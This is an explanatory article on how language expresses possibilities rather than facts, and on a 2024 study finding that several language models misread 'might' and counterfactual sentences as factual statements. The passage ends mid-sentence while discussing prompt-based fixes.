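# Can language models keep hypothetical statements apart from facts?

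## What does it mean for a sentence to describe a possibility and not a fact?

Modal displacement is the ability to talk and think about situations other than the actual one, such as what might be going on next door, what the law demands, or what would have happened if the war had gone the other way. It is common in ordinary prose. A radiologist writes that a shadow on a scan may be a tumour, and a lease sets out what happens if the tenant stops paying. A reader who concludes from these texts that there is a tumour or that rent is unpaid has misread them. People now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for a good deal of their reading, so it matters whether the models keep such statements apart from facts. Linguists and philosophers had worked out most of the theory behind that question long before these programs existed.

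Three sentences about an invented people show the contrast:

1. The Zogloxians fought for women's rights.
2. The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights.
3. If they had been freer, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights.

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) invented the Zogloxians for a reading test in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, so a reader can learn about them only from the test's text.

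Someone who asserts sentence 1 claims that a fight took place, while someone who asserts sentence 2 claims only that such a fight is compatible with what people know. Sentence 3 links the Zogloxians' fight to their freedom, and normally suggests that they had too little freedom and never fought. Sentences 2 and 3 are hypothetical statements, which present a situation as possible, supposed or contrary to fact without asserting that it holds. Neither of them entails sentence 1. (A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is.) Sentence 3 is also a conditional, with an "if" part, called the antecedent, and a "then" part, called the consequent. It is a counterfactual because it concerns a situation that the speaker takes to be untrue or unlikely.

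### Where the idea comes from, and how early children have it

The term "displacement" goes back to the linguist Charles Hockett. In *The Origin of Speech*, Hockett (1960) listed thirteen design features that all human languages share, so that zoologists could check other communication systems for each of them. Displacement, one of these features, lets speakers talk about things remote in space or time. Hockett thought humans were "almost unique" in having it. He wrote "almost" because honeybees dance to tell the hive about nectar somewhere else.

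Matthewson (2016), in *Modality*, extends displacement from distant places to possible worlds, following the linguists von Fintel and Gillies. For example, Matthewson's parents could have named their daughter Super Princess Lisa Superhero Easter Bunny. They did not, but English speakers can still talk about the possible worlds in which they did. Matthewson makes three claims about this modal displacement, all qualified by "as far as we know": it is unique to human language, every language has it, and children acquire it early. Basmov and colleagues quote the three claims but omit the qualification, which matters because the evidence is better for some of the claims than for others.

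Matthewson expects that speakers everywhere can talk about permission, obligation and ability, though an expectation is weaker evidence than a survey of the world's languages would be. Languages also divide these meanings among their words and endings differently. In St'át'imcets, a Salish language, a single ending covers both permission and obligation, which English splits between "may" and "must", and a different form expresses ability. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) recount an old idea that every language can express the same meanings by one kind of sentence or another, but they also note that linguists still argue over whether any universal is free of exceptions.

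"Early" is the claim in most trouble. Matthewson's evidence is the talk of two-year-olds, who say things like "you can't get it till it's Mother's Day". That is talk of permission, obligation and ability. "Might" and "would have" are another matter, and the experiments that Phillips and Kratzer, in *Decomposing modal thought*, review spread the relevant abilities over a decade or more of childhood:

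- At about twelve months, infants watch three yellow objects and one blue one bounce around a container, and look longer when the blue one comes out. If a wall blocks the yellow objects, the pattern reverses. Some grasp of what could happen next seems to be there already.
- At two and a half, children who want an orange gumball choose the machine that holds only an orange one over the machine that holds an orange and a purple one.
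- At about four, children who have to catch a ball dropped into a forked tube begin to cover both exits. Younger children cover one.
- At about six, they manage the same trick when the outcome is already settled but hidden from them. Four- and five-year-olds put out two trays if an experimenter has yet to draw a block from a bag of two colours, and only one tray if the block is already waiting behind one of two doors.
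- Counterfactuals come last. Two children, Susie and Max, walk across a kitchen in muddy shoes. Would the floor still be dirty if Susie had taken hers off? Most children under eight say no, forgetting Max, and some psychologists put full mastery as late as thirteen.

Psychologists disagree about what the forked tube shows. Leahy and Carey, and separately Redshaw and Suddendorf, conclude that children under four cannot represent alternative possibilities at all. Phillips and Kratzer think the task also requires finding an action that works whichever way the ball falls. They have good evidence for this, since three-year-olds pass at high rates when they first see the available actions, including covering both exits. The kitchen story has a similar weakness. Children do much better when Susie and Max cross the floor at different times and for different reasons, so the younger ones may have assumed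 that the two act together. Even so, "acquired early" fits talk of what is allowed much better than it fits "would have" or a "might" about a settled but unknown fact, which are the forms used in the Zogloxian sentences.

According to Phillips and Kratzer, chimpanzees pass a version of the forked-tube task that suits them better. This is evidence against the idea that only humans can think about possibilities, but not against Matthewson's claim of uniqueness, which is about language. Bees, for example, use dances to communicate about nectar, but as far as anyone knows, they don't communicate about nectar that would have been there if it had rained.

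### Possible worlds, "might" and "must"

A possible world is a way things could be, with every detail settled. The actual world is one possible world. The meaning of the sentence *p*, "the Zogloxians fought for women's rights", is the set of worlds in which they did. A person who asserts *p* claims that the actual world is in that set.

Modal words need one more ingredient, a relation of accessibility between worlds. Consider first the epistemic modals, words such as "might" and "must" when they say what the available evidence leaves open or settles. For these, a world *v* is accessible from a world *w* if *v* is compatible with the relevant evidence in *w*. Mandelkern, in *Modals and conditionals*, gives the standard definitions:

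- "Might *p*" is true at *w* when *p* holds in some world accessible from *w*.
- "Must *p*" is true at *w* when *p* holds in every world accessible from *w*.

"Might" works like "some" and "must" like "all", applied to possible worlds. You can't tell from "might *p*" whether *p* is true in the actual world, just as you can't tell from "some of these coins are dimes" whether the coin in your hand is a dime.

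"Might *p*" does not entail *p*, even though "It might be raining, but it isn't" sounds like a contradiction. If that sentence were a contradiction in classical logic, "might *p*" would entail *p*, since whatever cannot be true together with not-*p* entails *p*. "It might rain and it might not" would then entail that it will rain and that it won't. The sentence also differs from "For all we know it's raining, but it isn't". It makes sense to suppose that it isn't raining though for all we know it is, but it hardly makes sense to suppose that it might be raining but isn't. Mandelkern reviews four explanations and leans towards one on which "might" is limited by the information in its immediate context, so that "it isn't raining" reduces the set of possible worlds that "might" can range over. All four avoid the conclusion that "might *p*" entails *p*.

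"The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights, but they didn't" sounds fine. "Might have" is ambiguous in English. It can mean that perhaps they did fight, or that they had the chance and didn't take it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* makes the same distinction between how the past may turn out to have been and how the world could have been instead. Neither meaning implies that they fought.

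"Must *p*" is stronger, because it requires *p* to be true in every accessible world. If the accessible worlds are those compatible with what somebody knows, the actual world is among them, because nobody knows anything false, and so "must *p*" entails *p*. If they are only those compatible with what somebody believes, the actual world may not be among them, and *p* may be false. In Ovid's tale, Pyramus finds Thisbe's bloodstained shawl and concludes that a beast must have devoured her, when she is in fact hiding in a cave.

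"Must" and "may" also have a deontic use, for what rules or duties require and permit, as in "you must eat your dinner now". The linguist Angelika Kratzer's account covers both uses by giving each word a single meaning and letting context determine which use is meant. A joke in the teaching notes of Erlewine (2017) depends on the same flexibility in "can't". A teacher tells a student, "You can't sleep in class", and the student replies, "I know. You're talking too loud." The teacher means that the rules forbid sleeping, but the student's reply treats "can't" as meaning that the noise makes it impossible.

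In Kratzer's account, context supplies a modal base and an ordering source, both defined in Menéndez-Benito's (2007) course notes. The modal base determines which worlds are accessible from each world, and the ordering source ranks those accessible worlds. "Must *p*" is true when *p* holds in all the best-ranked accessible worlds.

Deontic "must" cannot be analyzed correctly without the ranking. Suppose someone has stolen a horse, and a judge says that the thief must return it. If the judge's "must" ranged over worlds in which everybody obeys every law, none of those worlds would contain a theft or a thief. So the modal base holds the facts of the case fixed, including the theft, and the ordering source ranks the remaining worlds by how well people obey the law afterward. In the best of these worlds, the thief returns the horse. The actual world may not be one of the best, so a deontic "must"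 never implies that the required act took place.

### Why "if" is harder than it looks

Logic textbooks offer a very simple meaning for "if", called the material conditional. It makes "if A, then B" false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives an example in its favor. A bag holds two balls, *x* and *y*, and at least one of them is red. That is enough to know that if *x* isn't red, *y* is. The material conditional supports this inference, which some more elaborate theories have trouble explaining.

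If "if" is read as the material conditional, any conditional with a false antecedent is true. When nobody touched the wire, "If she touched the wire, she got a shock" is true even if the wire was dead. A voter can reasonably think the Republicans will probably lose and also reject "If they win, they will double income tax". On this reading she would be contradicting herself, because a conditional is probably true when its antecedent is probably false. The reading does not work for counterfactuals at all. The Zogloxians were not freer, so "If they had been freer, they would have fought" and "If they had been freer, they would not have fought" would both be true, as would every other conditional with the same antecedent.

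The material reading also gets denials wrong. On that reading, denying "If Patch is a rabbit, she is a rodent" means asserting that Patch is a rabbit and not a rodent. Mandelkern points out that the denial is correct whatever sort of animal Patch is, simply because rabbits are not rodents.

The philosopher Paul Grice defended the material conditional by attributing its apparent counterexamples to the norms of conversation. On his view, someone who knows that John is in the pub and says "If he's not in the pub, he's in the library" says something true but misleading, because a helpful speaker would have said that John is in the pub. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the problem arises even when nobody speaks, since a person can believe that John is in the pub and disbelieve the conditional. That seems decisive against Grice's defence. Mandelkern reports that specialists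 largely regard the approach as a dead end, though it keeps some prominent supporters. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) is a recent work on their side.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis instead use possible worlds to analyze counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) states the rule as follows: "if *q*, would *p*" is true when *p* holds in all the closest accessible worlds where *q* is true. The closest worlds are those that otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one. This version of the rule leaves aside cases where worlds get closer and closer without end. Which worlds count as close is notoriously difficult to define and depends on the conversation. For example, it can be right to say that if Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, if the conversation is about his ruthlessness,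 or catapults, if it is about his weapons.

Kratzer reaches a similar result with a different analysis. For Kratzer, "if" restricts a modal in the consequent rather than connecting two sentences. It narrows the modal base by removing every world where the antecedent is false. If *f*(*w*) is the set of worlds accessible from *w* and *q* is the antecedent, the "if" clause reduces that set to *f*(*w*) ∩ *q*, and the modal then applies as usual to the remaining worlds. This fits "If it rained, the picnic might have been cancelled" naturally. When the consequent has no audible modal, Kratzer assumes a silent one, usually "must".

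### A worked example with four worlds

Let *q* be "the Zogloxians had more freedom than they did in *w*₁", where *w*₁ is the actual world. A historian has a chronicle which proves that they lived under a tyrant and breaks off before any mention of women's rights. Four worlds are enough:

| World | More freedom (*q*)? | Fought for women's rights (*p*)? | Compatible with the chronicle? | Closeness to *w*₁ |
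|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ (actual) | no | no | yes | *w*₁ itself |
| *w*₂ | no | yes | yes | closest after *w*₁ |
| *w*₃ | yes | yes | no | next |
| *w*₄ (a plague strikes) | yes | no | no | farthest |

When "might *p*" is based on the chronicle, the worlds accessible from *w*₁ are *w*₁ and *w*₂. The Zogloxians fought in *w*₂, so "might *p*" is true at *w*₁. But *p* is false at *w*₁, and one world where the premise is true and the conclusion false is enough to show that "might *p*" does not entail *p*. "Must *p*" is false at *w*₁ because *w*₁ is accessible from itself and the Zogloxians did not fight there.

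For "if *q*, would *p*", we no longer limit the accessible worlds to those compatible with the historian's evidence, because that evidence excludes every world in which the Zogloxians were freer. Suppose instead that all four worlds are accessible. *q* holds in *w*₃ and *w*₄, and *w*₃ is closer to *w*₁. The Zogloxians fought in *w*₃, so the counterfactual is true at *w*₁ even though *p* is false there, which means that the counterfactual doesn't entail *p* either. Kratzer's procedure gives the same result by restricting the set to *w*₃ and *w*₄, taking the closest world, and checking that *p* holds in it.

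The plague world, *w*₄, shows why closeness matters. If the counterfactual had to hold in every accessible *q*-world, *w*₄ would make it false. If a speaker adds the plague to the antecedent ("If they had been freer and a plague had struck, they would have fought"), *w*₄ becomes the closest world where the antecedent is true, and the new sentence is false. Adding information to the antecedent can therefore turn a true counterfactual into a false one. Some philosophers disagree, holding that the conversation has shifted to a different set of worlds between the two sentences.

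Stalnaker and Lewis disagree about whether worlds can tie for closest. If *w*₃ and *w*₄ are equally close, then on Lewis's account neither "they would have fought" nor "they would not have fought" is true, because the fight happens in only one of those worlds. Stalnaker allows no ties, so one of the two sentences has to be true.

Now suppose, using the same table, that *w*₂ is the actual world and that *w*₃ is closer to it than *w*₄ is. The chronicle is the same, so "might *p*" is true. The closest world with more freedom is *w*₃, so the counterfactual is also true. But in *w*₂ the Zogloxians did fight. Both hypothetical statements are therefore true in one world where *p* is false and in another where *p* is true, so neither statement entails *p* or its denial. A hearer may well infer from "would have fought" that no fight took place, and will usually be right, but this is a guess about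 the speaker, because the meaning of the sentence does not guarantee it.

Counterfactuals still carry information. On the Stalnaker and Lewis accounts, every world is the closest one to itself, so if *q* is actually true, the counterfactual and *q* together imply *p*. In Kratzer's theory this inference can fail, but only when one conditional is inside another. If a reader sees sentence 3 in a text and later learns from it that the Zogloxians did have that extra freedom, the reader can conclude that they fought.

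### Negation, doubt, rules and beliefs

Several other constructions sit close to the hypothetical ones, and a careless reader can confuse them.

| Sentence | What the speaker vouches for | Is *p* settled? |
|---|---|---|
| The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. | There was no such fight. | Yes, *p* is false |
| It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | The odds are against such a fight. | No |
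| The Zogloxians must, by law, fight for women's rights. | A law demands it. | No |
| If the Zogloxians were free, they fought for women's rights. | If they had freedom, the fight took place. | No |
| If they had been freer, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights. | With more freedom, the fight would have taken place. | No |
| The chronicler believes that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | The chronicler has this belief. | No |

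Unlike the other constructions, negation states a fact about the actual world, namely that *p* is false. Doubt is weaker, because "it is unlikely that *p*" leaves open worlds in which *p* is true. Basmov and colleagues class both "it is unlikely that" and "it is impossible that" as negative non-factives, although a speaker who says "impossible" has ruled *p* out altogether. Neither phrase gives anyone grounds to believe *p*. In a belief report, the worlds that matter are those compatible with someone's beliefs, and the actual world need not be one of them. Pyramus, for example, believed that Thisbe was dead when she was alive. A speaker who says "knows" instead of "believes" does vouch for *p*.

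The fourth row is a real conditional and the fifth is an unreal one. Real conditionals concern habits and open possibilities ("If she has time, she'll come"), and unreal ones concern situations that are unlikely or untrue ("If you had asked, she would have told you the truth"). The choice between them can affect whether a sentence is true. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly true, since somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is true only if there was a conspiracy. Real conditionals about the past also sound wrong after a denial of their antecedent. "Bob never danced. If Bob danced, Leland danced" is bizarre, while "Bob never danced. If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced" sounds natural.

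Despite the name, a counterfactual can have a true antecedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sick man called Jones: if he had swallowed arsenic, his symptoms would have been just the ones he has today. A doctor who says this may be arguing that Jones did swallow arsenic, so it is a mistake to read every "would have" as a denial that the condition was met.

### From the sentence to the reader

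Truth conditions determine what follows from a sentence, but a reader also has to interpret it in context. Psychologists describe this as keeping a running picture of the situation and updating it as new facts arrive. "There is a monster under my bed" adds a monster to the picture, but "There might be a monster under my bed" should not. Tulling, Law and colleagues (2020) looked for this difference in the brain in *Neural Correlates of Modal Displacement and Discourse-Updating under (Un)Certainty*. Volunteers read short stories while a scanner measured the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity. The key sentences differed by one word, as in "the king says that the squires do too" against "may too" or "must too".

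In both experiments, the factual versions produced more brain activity than the modal ones, though the regions differed depending on whose view of the situation the reader had to update. The modal versions did not increase activity in any of the analyses. These results are some evidence that people treat new facts differently from possibilities within about a second of reading the verb, but they provide no evidence of a separate process for handling possibilities.

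A language model, by contrast, is a program that has learned from an enormous body of writing to predict which piece of text comes next. It answers questions by making these predictions repeatedly. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and stores many facts in them. These stored facts are the model's parametric knowledge. A model can use them to answer "women's rights" when asked what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for, without being given a text to consult.

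In a text-grounded task, such as checking a claim against a report or extracting facts from a document, the model has to answer from the supplied text alone. Basmov and colleagues divide this into two requirements. The model has to understand the text, and it has to show context-faithfulness, which means answering from the text even when the text contradicts its parametric knowledge. Such a contradiction is called a knowledge conflict.

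Suppose a model is given sentence 2 or sentence 3 and asked, "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" The question presupposes, or takes for granted, that they fought for something, which neither text supports. Although the words "women's rights" appear where an answer normally would, the correct response is abstention, which means saying that the text does not answer the question. Abstention in this sense does not depend on the model's confidence or its knowledge of the world.

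The invented name matters because a model's parametric knowledge can hide a misreading. "Bigos is a stew" is a supported item because it matches what the model has stored about the Polish dish, so the model can answer correctly without using the sentence. "Bigos is a cake" is a contradicting item, and a model that fails on it may have interpreted the sentence correctly but answered from stored knowledge. "Zorg is a stew" is an imaginary item, with no connection to anything the model has stored. If a model is given a sentence saying that Zorg could have been a stew and answers that Zorg is one, stored knowledge can't explain the error.

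## Do models notice when a text only supposes something?

Basmov and colleagues asked five language models the Zogloxian question and published the results in April 2024. When the text stated that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights, all the models answered correctly nearly every time. When the text stated only that they might have fought, or would have fought in other circumstances, the models often gave the same answer, as though the text had reported a fact.

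Two of the five models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers mostly call ChatGPT after the chatbot it powered. The others were GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA 2 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. All five are now old. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for this version of GPT-4. OpenAI plans to shut down even the original GPT-5, which is more than a year newer than the experiment, on December 11. The results therefore describe the models of early 2024, and newer ones may well do better. The design is still worth a close look because, unlike most reading tests, it separates misreading a text from answering from what the model learned in training.

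### Fifty questions in eighteen versions

The questions come from WebQuestions, a set of simple factual questions that Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013) presented in *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*. Basmov and colleagues chose 50 that ChatGPT could answer correctly without a text, such as "What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for?" They made 50 supported items by pairing each question with ChatGPT's answer as the text, such as "Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights."

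To make the contradicting items, the researchers kept the question and changed the answer in the text, for example by having Wollstonecraft fight for immigrants' rights. For the imaginary items, they changed the name in both the text and the question, replacing Wollstonecraft with the Zogloxians. ChatGPT helped with the rewriting, and the researchers checked and edited every item by hand. ChatGPT's knowledge therefore determined what counted as supported for all five models. The other models could have stored different answers, but this is unlikely to matter much for facts as familiar as Germany's currency.

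Next, the researchers put every text into six constructions. Here is one imaginary item in all six, with the two conditionals slightly reworded:

| Construction | Text | Correct response to "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | women's rights |
| Negated | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. | None |
| "Unlikely" | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | None |
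| Modal verb | The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. | None |
| If-clause | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, their society might have become more equal. | None |
| Would-clause | If their society had been progressive, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights. | None |

Each question has eighteen versions, covering three kinds of content in six constructions, for 900 items in all. The question is worded the same way for every construction, so the right response is to abstain unless the text is affirmative. If the question were changed to "What might the Zogloxians have fought for?", the modal text would answer it.

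The researchers instructed each model to copy the shortest possible answer from the text, or to return "None" if the text did not answer the question. They tried several wordings of this prompt on 100 questions from an older reading test and kept the best one for each model. Two wordings worked about equally well for the GPT models, so the researchers report results for both, which makes eight combinations of model and prompt.

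Basmov and colleagues gave the models no solved examples, because the six constructions are so regular that a model could have learned from a few examples to write "None" whenever it saw "might", without understanding the word. They also kept each text to a single sentence, so that a wrong answer could not come from a long chain of reasoning or from specialist vocabulary. They argue that a model which fails on a text this simple will probably fail on a longer one too. This is reasonable but not certain, since a longer text can contain more hints that a situation is only imagined.

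### Why the people had to be invented

The scores on the affirmative texts support the case for using invented names. Every model scored perfectly or nearly perfectly on the supported items, but this proves little because the researchers had picked questions that ChatGPT could already answer.

GPT-3.5 with either prompt, and GPT-4 with one of its two prompts, scored below 70 out of 100 on the contradicting items. The sentences were almost certainly not too hard for them, because all the models were again close to perfect on the imaginary items, which are just as simple. Their scores on those items were only slightly below their scores on the supported items.

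LLaMA 2, Mixtral, and GPT-4 with its other prompt had almost no trouble with the contradicting texts. GPT-4's two prompts had scored almost the same on the older reading test, so its results did not show that one of them would make the model much more sensitive to a knowledge conflict.

### How the scoring works

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced the older reading test, SQuAD 2.0, in *Know What You Don't Know*. They paid people to write more than 50,000 questions about paragraphs that contain a plausible answer but no correct one. For instance, one paragraph names the Bald Eagle Protection Act and mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it. The act is therefore a plausible but wrong answer to "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" About half of the wrong answers that people and the computer systems of the time gave to such questions exactly matched the plausible one.

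Basmov and colleagues borrowed both the format and the scoring program. For a question that has an answer, the program calculates a measure called F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Let *P* be the share of the response's words that appear in the accepted answer, and *R* the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the response. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If the accepted answer is "women's rights" and the model writes only "rights", *P* is 1 and *R* is ½, so F1 is ⅔.

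Rajpurkar and colleagues explain in a footnote that when a question has no answer in the text, abstaining earns 1 and any other response earns 0. A model's average score on the modal texts is therefore the percentage of them on which it wrote "None". The same is true for the other four constructions that call for abstention.

In the Zogloxian experiment, a program that always wrote "None" would get a perfect score on five of the six constructions and zero on the affirmative texts, averaging 83 out of 100 if all six counted equally. On SQuAD 2.0, the same program would score 48.9 out of 100, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions have no answer. A high score for abstention is therefore meaningful only if the model also answers when it should. The five models did answer on the imaginary affirmative texts, so they were not simply abstaining from everything.

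The charted scores also depend on a rule about format. The program accepted a response only if it copied words from the text or began with "None". Otherwise the model had to try again, up to 15 times, before the researchers marked the question as skipped. For example, if the text mentioned only the Deutsche Mark, a model that answered "Euro" had to try again. The researchers also repeated all the tests without this rule and found the same trends.

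Each construction has 50 items of each kind, so one item is worth two points. Differences of a few points between models mean little, but the effects that matter here are much larger.

### What happened with the invented people

Most of the models handled simple negation well. They did slightly worse than on affirmative texts, which surprised the researchers, but all except Mixtral usually recognised that a text saying people did not fight for women's rights doesn't answer the question of what they fought for.

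The scores of all five models fell sharply on modal verbs and both kinds of conditional, and modal verbs were especially hard. Children learn these in a different order, mastering counterfactuals last, but the tasks are quite different, since the children reasoned about a muddy floor and the models copied words out of a sentence.

Results for "unlikely" fell somewhere in between, and they varied by model. GPT-3.5 handled it about as well as plain negation, particularly with one of its prompts. GPT-4 did noticeably worse on "unlikely" than on "not", and LLaMA 2 and Mixtral did much worse. Basmov and colleagues suggest that words like "unlikely" and "impossible" combine negation with modality, and that GPT-3.5 treats them as negations while the other models treat them as modals or as something in between.

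A simpler explanation fits GPT-3.5's results equally well. The model may have learned to treat "not", "un-" and "im-", but not "might" or "would have", as signs that a question has no answer. It could then do well on negation without working out what a negated sentence implies about the world. The scores don't distinguish between the two explanations, because the model would correctly answer "None" in either case.

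The researchers found that in 94.64% of ChatGPT's errors on the imaginary texts, the model ignored the words that cancel the entailment and answered as if the text were affirmative. For example, it answered "Women's rights" when given the would-clause about a progressive society and asked what the Zogloxians fought for.

The 95% is a share of ChatGPT's errors, not of all its answers. When the model went wrong, it almost always did so by ignoring the "might", rather than by inventing an answer or picking unrelated words from the sentence. "Ignored" describes only the response, since a model could have registered the "might" and still given the only phrase in the text that fits the question. It is debatable how bad an answer that would be.

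### How people do on a similar task

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, had already compared models with people on a closely related problem. They wrote 100 pairs of sentences like "Mike allegedly worked all night" and "Mike worked all night", and made nine versions of each pair with adverbs such as "allegedly", "supposedly", "possibly" and "probably". They asked the models whether the second sentence was true, false or neutral given the first. The correct answer was always "neutral", because the first sentence leaves open whether the second is true.

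For the human benchmark, three paid annotators judged each of 100 sampled pairs, and the majority decided.

| Who judged | Chose "neutral" |
|---|---|
| People | 100% |
| GPT-4, earlier version | 70% |
| GPT-4, later version | 38% |
| ChatGPT | 9% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 (an older, non-chat version) | 5% |

In about 80% of cases, ChatGPT concluded that Mike had worked all night.

The later GPT-4 also did badly on reports of hopes and beliefs. "I hope Crown Princess Mary has given birth" does not imply that anyone has given birth, but the model accepted 97% of inferences of this type, none of which a majority of people accepted.

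Unlike the reading test, this one included many cases where the inference holds. The later version of GPT-4 did very well when the right choice was "true" and much worse when it was "neutral", while the earlier version showed the opposite pattern. So part of the gap between 70% and 38% may come from a general preference for one of the choices, though the table doesn't show how much. The reading test has a similar weakness, since "None" is correct for every text that isn't affirmative. But the people in the 2023 test did well on both kinds of case, scoring 100% on the adverbs and accepting every sampled inference from "Crown Princess Mary has given birth" to "someone has given birth".

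### What changes when the model already has an answer

Basmov and colleagues next compared the imaginary items in the reading test with the supported and contradicting ones. If a model relies only on the text, its results should be the same for all three. "Mary Wollstonecraft might have fought for women's rights" answers the question no better than the same sentence about immigrants' rights or about the Zogloxians.

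On texts that called for abstention, the models generally scored lower on supported items than on imaginary ones, and higher on contradicting items. The exception was LLaMA 2, which scored no higher on contradicting items than on imaginary ones, and sometimes lower. The gaps were widest for modals and conditionals.

With negation, the gaps were small and had a different pattern. The models did best on the invented people and slightly worse on both kinds of real-world content. The OpenAI models did worst when the negated sentence was about a true fact, while LLaMA 2 and Mixtral did worst when it was about a false one.

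On affirmative and negated texts, stored knowledge had practically no influence on the answers of Mixtral or of GPT-4 with its better prompt. It did influence their answers on texts with "might" and "would have", so a researcher who tested only affirmative and negated texts would have judged both models context-faithful.

To find out why the models scored as they did, the researchers read 2,880 responses to supported and contradicting items, 480 for each construction. The eight combinations of model and prompt produced at least 800 such responses per construction, and the researchers do not explain how they chose the 480. The percentages that follow are therefore best taken as rough.

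On the affirmative texts, nearly all the errors were abstentions. For example, the model was given a text stating that Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights, but answered "None" when asked what she fought for. On contradicting items, abstentions made up 93% of the errors. In the other 7%, the model answered from what it had learned in training rather than from the text. For example, it answered "The Euro" after reading that Germany's currency is now the Deutsche Mark.

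On the other five constructions, the most common error was again to treat the text as affirmative. One text said that if Ryan Reynolds had made different romantic choices, he would have been married to Scarlett Johansson in 2012. When asked who he was married to in 2012, the model named Johansson. Such errors made up 48.25% of the total, about half the share the researchers found for ChatGPT on the invented people.

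Some of the other errors were answers from stored knowledge. These made up 22% of the mistakes on contradicting items and were most frequent with negation. For example, a model might read that the Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now and answer "Euro", which is true but not mentioned in the text. The researchers found this kind of error only on contradicting items, as expected, because on a supported item the text and stored knowledge give the same answer, so nobody can tell which one the model used.

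That overlap probably also explains why the models gave so many wrong answers on supported items. "Women's rights" appears in the sentence, fits the question, and matches what the models have stored about Wollstonecraft. In the Zogloxian version, the phrase still appears in the sentence and fits the question, but it doesn't match any stored knowledge. The extra match made the models more likely to answer with the phrase, even when the rest of the sentence had cancelled the claim.

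The high scores on contradicting items may not show that models notice when a text is hypothetical. "None" is the correct answer for "Mary Wollstonecraft might have fought for immigrants' rights", but the models that were sensitive to knowledge conflicts often also wrote "None" for the affirmative text, "Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights", where it is wrong. In those models, a clash with a stored fact was enough to cause abstention, so "might" may have played no part in their correct answers. Basmov and colleagues conclude that the models are frequently "right for the wrong reasons" on these items.

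When a text conflicted with its stored knowledge, LLaMA 2 abstained less often than the other models and gave the stored answer more often, which accounted for 30% of its errors. It therefore missed the points that the others gained just by abstaining. The researchers attribute its unusual scores to this difference, and don't think it understood hypothetical statements any better or worse than the others.

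### A guess about the steps in between

Basmov and colleagues used these errors to form a working hypothesis that the models answer in two stages. The model first determines whether the text answers the question, and may get this wrong by missing a word such as "might". It then checks its parametric knowledge, and the response depends on the result.

| First decision | What the model has stored | Predicted response |
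|---|---|---|
| The text has no answer | Nothing (imaginary) | "None" |
| The text has no answer | An answer (supported or contradicting) | "None" or the stored answer |
| The text has an answer | The same answer (supported) | That answer |
| The text has an answer | A different answer (contradicting) | Usually "None"; LLaMA 2 often gives the stored answer |

They do not state what happens when the text seems to contain an answer and the model has none stored. Presumably the model answers from the text, as the models did with the affirmative sentences about the Zogloxians.

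The hypothesis explains a good deal. If a model overlooks "might" in the sentence about Wollstonecraft and women's rights, the answer it finds in the text matches its stored knowledge, so it gives that answer. If the sentence is about immigrants' rights instead, the two answers differ, so the model abstains and is marked correct even though it overlooked "might".

Models usually take the other route with negated texts. They detect the "not" and treat the text as having no answer, but then they find one in their stored knowledge and sometimes give it. This would explain why answers from stored knowledge were most frequent with negation, and why the models handled negation best when the texts were about the Zogloxians, about whom they had nothing stored.

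The hypothesis fits both GPT-4 with its better prompt and Mixtral less well. If it were right, these models should abstain when a text conflicts with their stored knowledge, but on affirmative texts they answered from the text. If they had then overlooked "might" completely, they should also have answered "immigrants' rights" to the modal version, about as often as they answered "women's rights" for the Zogloxians. Instead they abstained more often on the contradicting items, most likely because "might" had some effect on them. It may have made the choice between answering and "None" close enough for a conflicting fact to tip it towards "None" and an agreeing fact towards an answer.

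If so, these two models noticed "might" but gave it too little weight, which is a milder fault than missing it. The responses alone can't show whether this is true, because Basmov and colleagues derived their two stages from the same errors the stages are meant to explain. They say that confirming the idea would take further evidence.

### Three attempts to fix it with better prompts

The models may only have needed clearer directions, so Basmov and colleagues tried a range of techniques on the 100 SQuAD questions they had used to choose their prompts, then tested three of the techniques on the full set of items.

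The simplest approach was to tell the model explicitly to ignore its own world knowledge and answer from the text alone. The researchers looked for the best wording for each combination of model and prompt. The instruction raised most models' scores. That makes sense for the Wollstonecraft items, where stored knowledge was part of the problem. It is less clear how the instruction would help with the Zogloxian items, since the models had no knowledge of Zogloxians to ignore. The published averages do not separate the two kinds of items.

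If the model gave an answer, the second technique added a follow-up question about whether the text contained evidence for it. If the model replied "no", the researchers changed the answer to "None". This improved the scores further for most models. The researchers suggest that models may be better at judging whether a text supports a claim than at answering questions about the text.

There are two reasons to be careful with that suggestion. First, the check can replace an answer with "None" but can never replace "None" with an answer. Apart from random variation between runs, it therefore cannot lower the score on texts where "None" is always correct, and the averages that Basmov and colleagues chart for the three techniques include only those texts. Any harm would show up on the affirmative texts, where the check could throw out a good answer. Second, most of the models did terribly on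 the test with "allegedly", where they judged whether one sentence supports another rather than answering a question.

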